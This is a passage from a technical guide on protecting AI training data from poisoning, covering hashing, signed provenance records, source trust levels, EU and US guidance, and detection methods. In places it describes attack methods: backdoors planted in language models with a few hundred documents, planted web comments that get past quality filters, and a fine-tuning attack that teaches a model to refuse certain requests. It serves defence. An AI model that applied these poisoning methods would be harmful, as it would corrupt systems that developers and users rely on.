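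A public log also helps against a dishonest publisher, or an intruder with the publisher's key, who could sign two different lists and send the altered one to a single victim. Both signatures would be valid. Carlini and colleagues suggest that publishers enter every link, caption and hash in a public log, much as issuers of website security certificates already do. A victim could then see that their list differed from everyone else's.

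### The order of the checks

A developer who controls the data from their arrival can protect them in five steps.

1. Hash every file on first receipt, before anyone opens, cleans or converts it, and keep an untouched copy. If the publisher supplies hashes, compare them now. An edit made before this step becomes part of the record.
2. Sign the list of hashes, or the root, with a key that the programs handling the data cannot use.
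3. Store the list and the signature apart from the data, under different accounts. If one stolen password opens both places, the separation is worth nothing.
4. Verify the data at every handover, for example when they go to a labelling contractor, come back, move to another storage service or reach the training cluster. Cleaning and labelling change the data on purpose, so each of those steps should first check its input against the old list and then produce a new signed list for its output.
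5. Verify again when training reads the data.

The last step is needed even after the fourth because somebody can alter the training copy between the final check and the moment the program reads it. Gan and Ghodsi argue that data should ideally be checked before every use, citing an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It is safest for the training program to hash the bytes in memory that it is about to train on.

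Hashing at that point takes time. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If each weight takes four bytes, that is about 250 megabytes a second, and at that rate a single processor would need more than four and a half days to hash 100 terabytes of pictures. Each file has its own hash, so many processors can share the work.

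*Sentry* moves the hashing to the GPUs that do the training. Its fastest configurations checked datasets up to 180 times as fast as the researchers' CPU version. *Sentry* attaches a hash to each example because training programs shuffle their data, so one batch can mix examples from several publishers. It assumes that the machine doing the checking has not been compromised, since an intruder who controls that machine can switch the check off.

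The developer should decide in advance what to do if a check fails. People who have to decide under pressure will be tempted to ignore the failure, especially if an expensive training run is waiting.

| What the check finds | Common innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One file has a different hash | Interrupted download or failing disk | Keep the odd file for examination, restore the original and check who could have written to it |
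| A listed file is missing | Incomplete copy | Restore it, since deleting examples can also mislead a model |
| The dataset contains a file that isn't on the list | Leftover temporary file | Exclude it from training and find out where it came from |
| Most files have different hashes | The publisher converted or reissued the data | Treat it as a new dataset and review it from the start |
| The signature doesn't fit the list | Expired certificate or wrong version of the list | Stop the run until someone finds the genuine list |

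A program that checks only the files on the list will miss any unlisted file, so it must also confirm that every file in the dataset is on the list. The developer should keep the changed file from the first row, because comparing it with the original shows exactly what somebody changed. Searching a dataset for suspicious examples never gives such a direct answer.

### Hashes for link-based datasets

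The procedure is harder to apply to link-based datasets, because the pictures can change after the publisher collects the links. Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers include the SHA-256 hash of each picture alongside its link. The download program would hash every picture it receives and discard any that doesn't match. Someone who bought an expired domain could then withhold pictures but not replace them.

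Two of the ten datasets in the study, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but few people used them. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each of the two and found only one per dataset that could verify hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program.

After the researchers disclosed the weakness, the publishers of six datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) added hashes of the image contents. The researchers also published a backup set of hashes and gave img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains, an option to verify hashes. But the publishers of three later datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, released them without hashes. Hashes also detect changes only in the data they cover. One release of LAION-5B came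 with hashes of each web address and caption, which can't show whether the image has changed.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of CC-3M a strict hash check would discard, using the original files from 2018. In 2023 they downloaded the same links again. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, and a strict check would discard them, leaving a third of the original dataset.

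Websites change pictures for ordinary reasons, such as saving them in a more compact format, cropping them or uploading a sharper version. If an attacker had altered 1,000 of the CC-3M pictures, only about one in 1,800 of the mismatches would come from the attack, too few for anyone to find by investigating them. When the researchers searched CC-3M for signs of a past attack, they compared hashes and found two domains that seemed to have changed hands and now served different pictures. In both cases the original owner had merely let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images.

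Hashes protect a dataset only from the day someone computes them, so a publisher who adds them late may be hashing data that has already changed. Almost half of LAION-400M's pictures had changed by August 2022. Unless someone recorded the dataset's hashes during the original collection, the hashes describe a later copy, and any altered picture in that copy now has an official hash.

Even when the publisher can't distribute the pictures themselves, a developer can download them once, hash them on arrival and train only from the stored copy. This doesn't undo changes made before the download, but it stops the dataset from changing between training runs.

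### Why tolerant hashes can be fooled

A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so it should stay about the same when the picture's size or format changes. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records which squares are brighter than average. Two pictures count as the same if their hashes are similar enough. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes with its list of links.

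Checking perceptual hashes instead of SHA-256 hashes would keep many of the 1.8 million changed pictures in CC-3M. But Carlini and colleagues conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully prevent their attack, because an attacker can adjust an altered picture until its perceptual hash matches the original. Small changes to a picture change its perceptual hash gradually, so a search program can measure whether each adjustment brings the hash closer to the target. With SHA-256, even a small change produces a hash that looks random, so the program has nothing to guide its search.

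Often the attacker wouldn't need to search. Many of the edits in earlier sections, such as a small sticker on a sign or an invisible change to the pixels, barely alter how a picture looks, so a check built to ignore small differences is likely to miss them.

A perceptual hash can still sort mismatches by their likely cause. It will flag a website that now returns an advertisement for every picture, as one repurchased domain in CC-3M did. A developer who wants to keep the pictures that pass should treat them as new, untrusted data, since a match doesn't rule out tampering.

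### Sources that keep changing

Hashes suit data that should stay the same. Much training data comes from sources that change daily, and Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, warn that such changes enter a dataset unnoticed unless the collecting program records the state of the source at the time of collection. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS save fixed versions of a dataset, so a team can record exactly which version a training run used even while collection continues.

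Most files in a growing dataset are usually finished. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines a standard format for describing datasets, gives the example of stock prices with one file per year. In 2023, the publisher can provide hashes for the 2000 to 2022 files, but should omit the hash for the 2023 file until the year ends, because that file changes every day and a hash would cause constant false alarms.

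A snapshot can still catch a bad edit that an editor removes an hour later. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to make this harder on Wikipedia, whose snapshots have followed a predictable order. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't tell when the program will reach a particular article. They put the average time until somebody reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If copying takes 24 hours in random order, the share of articles protected from a single edit is about

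1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90 per cent.

The paper gives 89.5 per cent. The remaining tenth is more than the earlier estimate of 6.5 per cent for the predictable order, but that estimate was a cautious lower bound. An attacker who knew the exact minute could get nearly any edit in, and random order removes that advantage.

The calculation assumes that the attacker gives up once an editor removes the change, but someone with many accounts could put it back each time. If the change stayed up for 2.5 hours each time, five rounds would cover 12.5 of the 24 hours and give it a slightly better than even chance of being in the snapshot.

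The other proposal is for Wikipedia to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. The snapshot would have to exclude other people's later edits, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. On English Wikipedia, editors reverted about 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave about a fifth as many bad edits.

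These percentages count only edits that somebody eventually reverted. They leave out plausible falsehoods that no editor noticed, so the real share of bad edits caught within a day must be lower. The researchers add that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, where corrections take longer. They report no change to Wikipedia's snapshots.

A developer can get part of the benefit without Wikipedia's help by comparing two successive English snapshots and training only on passages that appear in both. This is in effect the same as waiting about two or three weeks. To get around it, an attacker would have to get the same edit into both snapshots.

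A general web archive such as Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose every pair that appears on only one.

### What tools and hosts offer

Signing tools are further along for models than for datasets. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A separate file lists the model's files with their hashes and holds one signature over the whole list, so the original files don't change. The format works with plain keys, company certificates or Sigstore identities.

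NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue in this format, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated it. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described signing datasets as a future goal, and in July the signing project presented the extension to datasets in a conference talk, *From Model to Trust* (2025). The format already accepts datasets, so developers can sign their own now. The project still classed its software as alpha, an early stage of development, when it released *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) that October.

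Publishers often sign only part of a release. Arif and colleagues found that signing only the model weights didn't stop an attack through the unsigned files that came with them, and that signing everything would have prevented it. They say publishers on open hubs rarely sign every file. Similarly, if a publisher signs a dataset's photographs but not its table of labels, an attacker can change the labels without invalidating the signature.

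MLCommons' Croissant standard has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash. Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML all support the format, according to Google Research's *Croissant*. The hashes are optional, though the specification strongly recommends them for datasets with numbered versions. In the specification's first example, the values labeled SHA-256 have 32 characters, the length of an MD5 hash, instead of 64, so a program that compared them with real SHA-256 hashes would reject every file. The software also accepts a separate MD5 field, according to MLCommons' *Croissant*, but developers shouldn't rely on it when an attacker may have supplied the file.

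Hugging Face calculates hashes for the files it hosts, but as of June 2026 its standard loading function didn't check them unless the user asked. Hugging Face's *Build and load* says that by default the function checks the list of downloaded files, the number of parts in the dataset (such as training and test) and the number of examples in each part. These checks would detect 1,000 deleted examples but not 1,000 changed labels. The same page says that a failed check probably means the dataset's author changed the files, and it explains how to turn the checks off.

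Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a separate command that compares a user's local files with the hashes on Hugging Face's servers. The command lists any mismatches and reports failure, but it gives only a warning for missing or extra files unless the user sets an option. It detects damage on the user's own machine but is much weaker against an intruder at the host, because an altered file uploaded through a stolen account gets a new hash that matches it.

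A developer can guard against later uploads by downloading one fixed revision. Hugging Face accepts a branch name, a tag or a commit hash, which identifies one saved version. Only the commit hash is safe to rely on, because an account holder can move a branch or recreate a tag. A developer who can't trust the host itself can use their own list of hashes. After the July 2026 breach, anyone who had recorded hashes in June could check whether a hosted dataset still matched, even if they hadn't kept the data.

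### Data altered before the first hash

A matching hash proves that a file is the same as the one somebody hashed earlier. If an attacker altered the file before it was first hashed, it will pass every later hash check. Hash checks will also miss a label that a dishonest annotator changed before the contractor delivered the data, or a false medical statement that was already on a web page when the crawler copied it. A valid signature on such a dataset shows only that the signer approved it, and an honest signer may not have known about the bad data.

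In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, although the case involved no attack on the dataset. Hashes recorded at collection would have matched every one of these images as long as the websites left them unchanged.

Strict checking can keep a bad file in use. Suppose an attacker alters a picture before the publisher hashes it, and the website's owner later notices and restores the original. A program that verifies hashes will then reject the original but accept the altered copies that developers downloaded earlier.

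## Recording where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and programs have done to it since. Developers need this record because a matching hash can show that a photograph hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not who supplied the photograph or why the developer accepted it. Someone has to write the record as the work happens, because a finished dataset rarely contains enough information to reconstruct its history.

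### A record for one batch

A convenient unit for these records is the batch, meaning the data that arrived together from one source. For each batch, the developer records the source, arrival time, collector and licence. Every later change gets its own entry with the version of the code that made it, the person who approved it, and the hash of the whole batch before and after the change.

Here is a record for an invented batch of photographs meant for a system that recognises road signs. The hashes in it have four characters, but real ones would have 64.

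| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Batch | Road signs, 2026-031 |
| Source | Cameras on 14 buses of the city transport department |
| Taken | 2 to 13 March 2026 |
| Received | 16 March 2026, 09:40 UTC |
| Collector | Staff member 0417, with download script version 5e1c |
| Licence | Contract of 9 January 2026, which allows training but not republication |
| Contents | 12,480 photographs without labels |
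| Hash on receipt | 9f3a |
| Approved for use | Staff member 0388, 17 March |

| Date | Change | Code version | Made by | Approved by | Photographs left | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Blur faces and number plates | b72d | Cleaning program | 0388 | 12,480 | 9f3a | 41c7 |
| 18 March | Remove duplicates | b72d | Cleaning program | 0388 | 12,170 | 41c7 | d08e |
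| 20 to 27 March | Add labels | Labelling tool 3.2 | Contractor, three people per photograph | 0352 | 12,170 | d08e | 77b2 |

The hash at the start of each step should match the hash at the end of the previous step. If the contractor had started from e5f1 instead of d08e, the photographs would have changed between 18 and 20 March, and the developer would have two days of access logs to search.

The code version lets a reviewer repeat a step. Running version b72d on the copy with hash 41c7 should remove the same 310 duplicates and produce hash d08e again. If someone had deleted 40 photographs of one rare sign by hand and recorded them as duplicates, the rerun would keep them and the hashes would differ. This check works only if the developer kept the intermediate copy. Blurring is harder to repeat, because an image network can produce slightly different pixels on different hardware. Nobody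 can rerun the labelling, so the developer should also store each annotator's answers.

### Linking records from source to training run

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) proposed an early way to link such records. They adapted their system, VAMP, from one that authenticates photographs, videos and audio clips. The creator of a dataset writes and signs a manifest, a small file containing an identifier, the location of the master copy, the format, a copyright notice and the hashes of the data and labels. Anyone who derives something from the dataset writes a new manifest that points to the manifests of everything that went into it. For example, a fine-tuned model's manifest points to those of the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data.

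A signature alone doesn't prove when it was made, since the signer may control the clock. VAMP therefore also records each manifest, or its hash, in a shared ledger that preserves the order of publication, so nobody can backdate a June manifest to March. VAMP's key fields don't include who collected the data or who approved a change, so a manifest would need extra fields to hold the bus record.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, a framework from Intel Labs, make the pointer itself a hash. Write R₁ for the signed record of the bus photographs' arrival, R₂ for the cleaning, R₃ for the labelling, R₄ for the training run and H for the hash function. Then

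R₂ contains H(R₁), R₃ contains H(R₂), and R₄ contains H(R₃).

If someone later replaces the collector's number in R₁, the hash of R₁ no longer matches the value inside R₂. Changing R₂ to match breaks the link from R₃, and so on up to the training run. To hide the change, the forger would have to replace and re-sign every later record, and a public log might still hold the originals.

Several general formats for signed records exist. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that *in-toto*, a framework from software security, gives each statement a subject, a type and a claim. For the duplicates, the subject would be the batch with hash d08e, the type might be "data cleaning", and the claim would be that version b72d produced it from 41c7. A bill of materials, another common format, lists what a product contains. It can include a model's training dataset, but not who changed the dataset or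 whether anyone reviewed the change.

### Who writes the training record

A training team that writes its own record can leave data out. It might list the bus photographs truthfully but omit 500 other pictures used in the run, and all the hashes in the record would still match.

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) have the training platform write the record. Users can upload data, a model and settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting record. In tests on very small jobs, writing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The prototype accepts only a few approved kinds of training, which rules out most custom work. It also covers only the training step, and the researchers leave linking several records automatically to future work.

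Atlas lets developers keep their own training code but runs it in a protected area of the processor, which signs a description of what ran. Before a step accepts an input, Atlas checks the signatures, compares the hash with the expected one, confirms that the earlier step ran as planned and follows the chain back as far as the developer's policy requires. In early tests on small language models, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues say that it is still difficult to support graphics processors, which are used to train large models. A third approach uses cryptographic proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using provenance records to fix which datasets a run may use and proofs to show which batches it did use.

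The developer also has to decide what to do when a record is missing or fails verification. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) suggest a gate in front of the training system that allows, quarantines or blocks each dataset and logs the reason. A dataset with insufficient evidence stays in quarantine until a person reviews it. This is a position paper without test results yet, so it is unknown how often such a gate would delay harmless data.

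### Questions that a hash leaves open

Suppose 3,000 photographs of stop signs appear in the storage for the road-sign system. Someone hashed them last week along with everything else, so every later hash check passes. The developer can search the records for their hashes to find out whether they belong to a batch that a named person approved from a source the developer chose. If they aren't in the records, they may be left over from a colleague's experiment, or an intruder may have added them. Either way, they should stay out of training until somebody can explain where they came from.

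Records also show who changed a batch by the approved route, whereas the list of write access described earlier covers everyone who could have changed it. If the labelling contractor discovers in August that one annotator sold false labels, the developer can look up every batch that the contractor labelled and use the stored answers to find the photographs that this annotator saw. An intruder who changes the data won't add an entry, but the change will cause a mismatch between the hash recorded at the end of one step and the hash recorded at the start of the next.

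The developer then needs to know which models trained on those batches. A record can point only to earlier records, because later ones don't exist when someone signs it. So the developer follows the pointers back from every training record and keeps the records that lead to an affected batch. The search also has to include models fine-tuned from an affected model. It will miss any run that nobody recorded, such as a quick experiment whose weights a colleague later reused.

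### Choosing how far to trust each source

A developer who records the source of each batch of data can apply different rules to different batches. One workable scheme is to rank sources by who can add or change data in them.

| Level | Example | Who can write | Sensible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own collection | Cameras that the developer installs | Named staff | Hash on arrival and check a sample |
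| 2. Supplier under contract | The bus photographs | The supplier's staff | Also compare hashes with the supplier's and relabel a sample |
| 3. Public source with editors | Wikipedia | Anyone, though editors remove many bad edits | Also fix one snapshot and keep only text that survives into the next |
| 4. Open web | Pages from a general crawl | Anyone | Also require agreement between independent sites, and keep out of fine-tuning |

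The level should depend on who can edit the text, not on the source's reputation. A newspaper's articles might deserve level 2, but the reader comments below them are level 4, and text extraction can put both in one document. Levels also become outdated, since a trusted site becomes an unknown one on the day its domain changes owners.

A backdoor depends more on the number of altered documents than on their share of the data, so keeping the share of open data small isn't enough. Limiting the number of documents per site helps against an attacker who owns a few sites. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 50 sites to publish the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. The limit does little against comments, because one person can post on 250 sites that belong to other people.

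The road-sign project would lose little by excluding level 4 altogether, since the buses can photograph as many signs as it needs. Excluding it would remove most of the data for a general language model. A developer who used only the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3 would keep about one document in 1,500, by Graf and colleagues' figures. An encyclopedia also has little dialogue or dialect, and many languages have few edited sources of any kind. With only three trusted suppliers, a developer would have little to check them against, so one compromised supplier would do more damage.

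A compromise is to accept open data for pretraining and only data from levels 1 and 2 for fine-tuning, where fewer altered examples are enough to plant a backdoor. That protects the smaller dataset, which people can realistically inspect. It doesn't remove a backdoor the model learned from the open web.

### What official guidance and law ask for

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends that organisations keep a signed, append-only database of changes to their data, so that nobody can alter the data's history unnoticed. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision personally. Anyone who permanently crops or resizes an image should add it as a new entry and document the change. The training system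 should check the database's certificate at the start of each run, and if the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

The sheet recommends using authoritative sources where possible. For web crawls, it calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommends favouring material that appears on many different sites. It advises organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data not to use it for now.

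Some of the sheet's advice is weaker. It suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but a supplier who has never checked the data can honestly sign such a certificate. It also recommends adding clean data until they outnumber the altered examples, but in later experiments this barely changed the number of altered documents needed to create a backdoor. In one study, the extra clean data strengthened the hidden behaviour. The sheet is not binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

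The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification. Article 10 requires their training, validation and testing data to meet quality criteria. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean the data and where the data come from, and the datasets must be as free of errors as possible. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, including data poisoning. Neither article prescribes hashes or signed records, but a provider with records like the one for the buses could much more easily show where its data came from.

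Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under existing EU safety laws. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force and gives the previous date for Annex III systems as 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

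*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) maps the AI Act and two other governance frameworks onto the stages of building a language model. It found that most requirements to produce evidence apply near deployment, while developers choose their data much earlier, at the stage regulators see least. The mapping is based on the researchers' own judgement of each provision rather than on a survey of what companies do.

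### Accurate records of bad data

An accurate record can still describe a malicious source, just as a file altered before it was first hashed can still match its hash. If a Wikipedia snapshot contains a planted falsehood, the developer's record would still give the right date, licence and hash. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their platform, which will accept a poisoned dataset if its format is valid. The record still helps once somebody spots the error, because it leads to the snapshot and then to the article's public edit history.

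Records of approval have a similar weakness. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating signed records as proof that a system is safe or that a person with authority agreed. If the cleaning program wrote "approved by 0388" in the bus record, the entry doesn't prove that staff member 0388 approved anything. They have to sign it with their own key, and even then they may have looked at only twenty of the 12,170 photographs they approved.

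### Forged records

Batzolis and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data. Chaining the records makes them hard to alter later, but the person who first writes a record can lie. Atlas's designers expect some producers to declare their inputs inaccurately, and argue that tracking every dependency exposes the omissions. That can work only for steps that Atlas monitors. If a supplier lists "bus cameras" as the source of pictures that came from an image generator, nothing later in the chain will contradict it.

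The best way to check the first record is to compare it with one made by someone else. The transport department could sign its own count and hash before sending the photographs, so a dishonest collector would need an accomplice there to falsify the record. Rerunning the cleaning code provides a similar check on the entries made during cleaning.

An attacker who steals the signing keys can defeat most of these protections. The *AIBoMGen* prototype signs every record with one key pair, so a thief could forge the record of any model. VAMP's designers assume that their service, its database, the operating systems and the certificate issuers are all secure. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, developers shouldn't assume that a company hosting data is secure. Giving each team its own key, stored in hardware that prevents it from being copied out, would limit the records an attacker could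 forge after one theft.

### Missing records

For web pages, the crawler can record the address, the time and the hash, but not who wrote a comment or who controls the domain. Almost no page comes with a signed history, so a gate that required one would quarantine nearly the whole crawl. The practical choice is to enter "unknown" and assign the data to level 4. Language models can guess at missing provenance, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that they may invent it, and a guess looks like a fact once it is in the record.

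Published datasets often come with little information about where their data came from. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) audited 321 dataset cards, the description pages on Hugging Face, and found that only 18 per cent filled in the field for who produced the source data. The fields for annotators and curators were each filled in on just over 40 per cent of the cards.

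Popular datasets have more complete documentation pages. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that 86.0 per cent of the hundred most downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. The researchers counted a section as present if its heading matched, so these figures don't measure whether the text is accurate. Small, obscure datasets, which a developer might well use for fine-tuning, are the most likely to lack a record of where their data came from.

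A later audit of four repositories, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), gave the description of the examples a score of 0.92 out of 1. It found no information on how publishers manage older versions. Developers need the old version to see what changed between two releases, so this gap matters more here than the good score. None of the three audits tested whether the documentation was true.

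### Records that reveal too much

Detailed records are also useful to attackers. Batzolis and colleagues warn that such records can leak sensitive information about a company's systems. The bus record would show an outsider which contractor labels the pictures, which version of the cleaning code to study for weaknesses and which two employees to bribe or impersonate. A regular collection schedule would help an attacker time an edit, as Wikipedia's snapshot schedule does.

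A developer can keep the full record private and publish only its hash, then show the record to an auditor, who can confirm that nobody has changed it since. Hashing each field separately lets the developer reveal single fields. However, someone could guess a short entry from its hash. A four-digit staff number has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone could hash them all in well under a second and find the match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to each field before hashing it, then give the auditor that number along with the field.

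## Searching the data for harmful changes

If somebody altered the data before anyone hashed it, a developer can find the edit only by examining the contents. Every method for doing this relies on a guess about how altered examples differ from the rest, and an attacker who works out the guess can try to make edits that don't fit it. Methods that use only the text or pictures themselves take the least computation, and those that need a model trained on the suspect data take the most.

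### Why quality filters let malicious text through

Language-model developers already filter their web data, but Graf and colleagues point out that these filters are meant to remove poor writing and text that isn't natural language. The quality classifiers usually learn from stand-ins for quality, such as how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or how educational it is, and a fluent lie can score well on both. Because the classifiers judge whole pages, a bad comment can also get through if it appears below a good article.

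In one test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. The page with this comment passed the quality threshold for its topic, scoring about 0.003, roughly 300 times the required 0.00001.

Quality filters catch crude edits. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of backdoors planted in pretraining data, did not disguise its altered texts, and a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all of them as low quality. But an attacker can download the same classifier and rewrite the texts until they pass.

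Graf and colleagues propose three filters aimed at planted comments, which they haven't yet tested:

1. Comment-aware extraction separates readers' comments from the article, then drops them or filters them by their own quality and age.
2. Provenance-aware filtering flags pages where anyone can post without an account, or gives them less weight.
3. Temporal consistency checks compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared.

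The first filter would remove much honest conversation. The second would do less damage to the dataset, since by the researchers' own counts it would affect only about 0.8 per cent of pages. Neither filter helps if the attacker owns the site and writes the article.

### Comparing versions of a page

The third filter works for any source that the developer has copied more than once. A program extracts the text from each copy, lines up the paragraphs and marks those that appear only in the latest one. A reviewer can check the marked paragraphs, or the developer can hold them back until the next crawl shows they are still there, as with the successive Wikipedia snapshots described earlier. This requires little beyond storing the older copies.

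The developer has to assume that the earlier copy was clean and that bad text doesn't last. Wikipedia fits this fairly well because editors remove vandalism. On an abandoned travel blog, nobody may ever delete a planted comment, so it could still be there at the next crawl and pass as established text. The comment's timing may be a better clue. If it appears ten years after the article, in the same week as similar comments on forty other old posts, it is worth checking. Newly created pages have no earlier copy to compare against, and someone who owns a site can create as many as they like.

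### Requiring independent sources to agree

Carlini and colleagues suggested keeping only pictures that appear with the same caption on many websites. The same rule can also work for claims in text. For example, a program could extract every statement of a drug's maximum daily dose and count the sites that give each figure. If twenty sites agree and one differs, a reviewer checks the one that differs.

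An attacker's edit has an estimated 6.5 per cent chance of getting into English Wikipedia's snapshots. If the chance were the same at each of three independent sources, the chance of getting a false figure into all three would be 0.065³, or about 0.03 per cent. But many sites copy Wikipedia, so a single edit can turn up in several places. Counting web addresses would also make the Pravda network's many sites look like wide agreement. The developer therefore has to count near-identical texts as one source, and do the same for sites with a common owner.

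Agreement between sources is a useful test only for facts that many people write down. A correct new finding may appear in only one place so far, and there is no reason to expect sources to agree on opinions. The test suits narrow subjects such as medicine, where errors do serious harm and reliable sources are plentiful.

### Rechecking a sample of labels

For labelled data, a second person can relabel a sample without seeing the first answers. If a share ε of the labels is false, the chance that a random sample of m examples contains at least one false label is

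1 − (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose someone relabelled 40 stop signs as "speed limit 50" among the 12,170 road-sign photographs from the earlier example. A random sample of 500 would have about an 81 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but one or two extra errors wouldn't stand out among the ten or so honest mistakes in the sample.

Sampling each label separately works better than sampling the whole dataset at once. If 40 of the 800 photographs labelled "speed limit 50" are altered photographs of stop signs, a sample of 100 should contain about five of them. Annotators rarely confuse those two signs, so five would be hard to explain as honest mistakes.

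The method assumes that the attacker changed the labels, so it misses clean-label edits, whose labels are correct. Sampling also finds very little in a web crawl. If 250 of 100 million documents are altered, someone would have to read about 1.2 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

The reader would also have to recognise a harmful document. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested this with documents planted in the collections that some models search while answering, rather than in training data. Ten people with experience in language-processing research judged 600 documents. They flagged 83.3 and 56.7 per cent of the documents from two cruder attacks, but only 14.7 per cent of those from a new attack that used fluent text. They still rated the fluent documents somewhat lower than honest ones for fluency and coherence, so the two weren't indistinguishable. If readers of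 training data did no better, they would need to read about 8 million documents for the same 95 per cent chance of flagging a harmful one.

### Statistical outlier tests

Unlike people, a program can examine every document. It measures properties such as length, the share of rare characters or how poorly a language model predicts the text, then flags documents far outside the usual range. This should catch the random tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor. The method relies on altered examples looking unusual, and recent attacks on fine-tuning data have used examples that don't.

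*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on altered question-and-answer pairs. The researchers ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, and also had a language model judge the quality of each pair. Most of these configurations caught none of the altered pairs, which resembled ordinary material on the dataset's subject and contained nothing harmful or badly written.

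Another test drops the examples on which the model's loss stays high during training, on the theory that a model learns unaltered examples sooner than altered ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried this against an attack that taught a model with 7 billion weights to refuse certain requests. One per cent of the 10,000 training examples were altered. Removing the half with the highest loss removed 48 per cent of the altered examples, about the same as removing half the data at random. The researchers found that refusing was easier for the model to learn than answering, so there was no reason for its loss on the altered examples to stay high.

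### What false alarms cost

Even a detector that works well can produce a nearly useless list of suspects when altered documents are rare. Take 100 million documents with 250 altered ones, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of altered documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. It flags

250 × 0.9 = 225 altered documents, and
99,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 clean ones.

Only about one flagged document in 445 is altered. At a minute each, reading all the flagged documents would take one person about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one in about 444,000 clean documents for half the flagged documents to be altered.

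Deleting every document the detector flags, without reviewing any of them, is a much better trade-off. The developer loses 0.1 per cent of the data and leaves 25 altered documents in place. That is probably too few to create the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, which failed with 100. An attacker who knew about the detector would have to get 2,500 altered documents into the data instead of 250.

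A detector that flags unusual text will probably flag more poetry, dialect and writing in small languages, so the lost documents won't be a random selection. If all 100,000 false alarms fell on a language with 400,000 documents, the developer would lose a quarter of the documents in that language.

Published detectors can have much higher false-alarm rates than the 0.1 per cent above. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned pictures, removed 5 to 10 per cent of the examples from single clean collections. It removed 20 per cent from an equal mixture of several clean collections, perhaps because legitimate differences between them looked like tampering. The table compares false-alarm rates of 0.1 and 5 per cent for a detector that catches 90 per cent of altered examples.

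| Dataset | Altered examples | False-alarm rate | Altered examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are altered |
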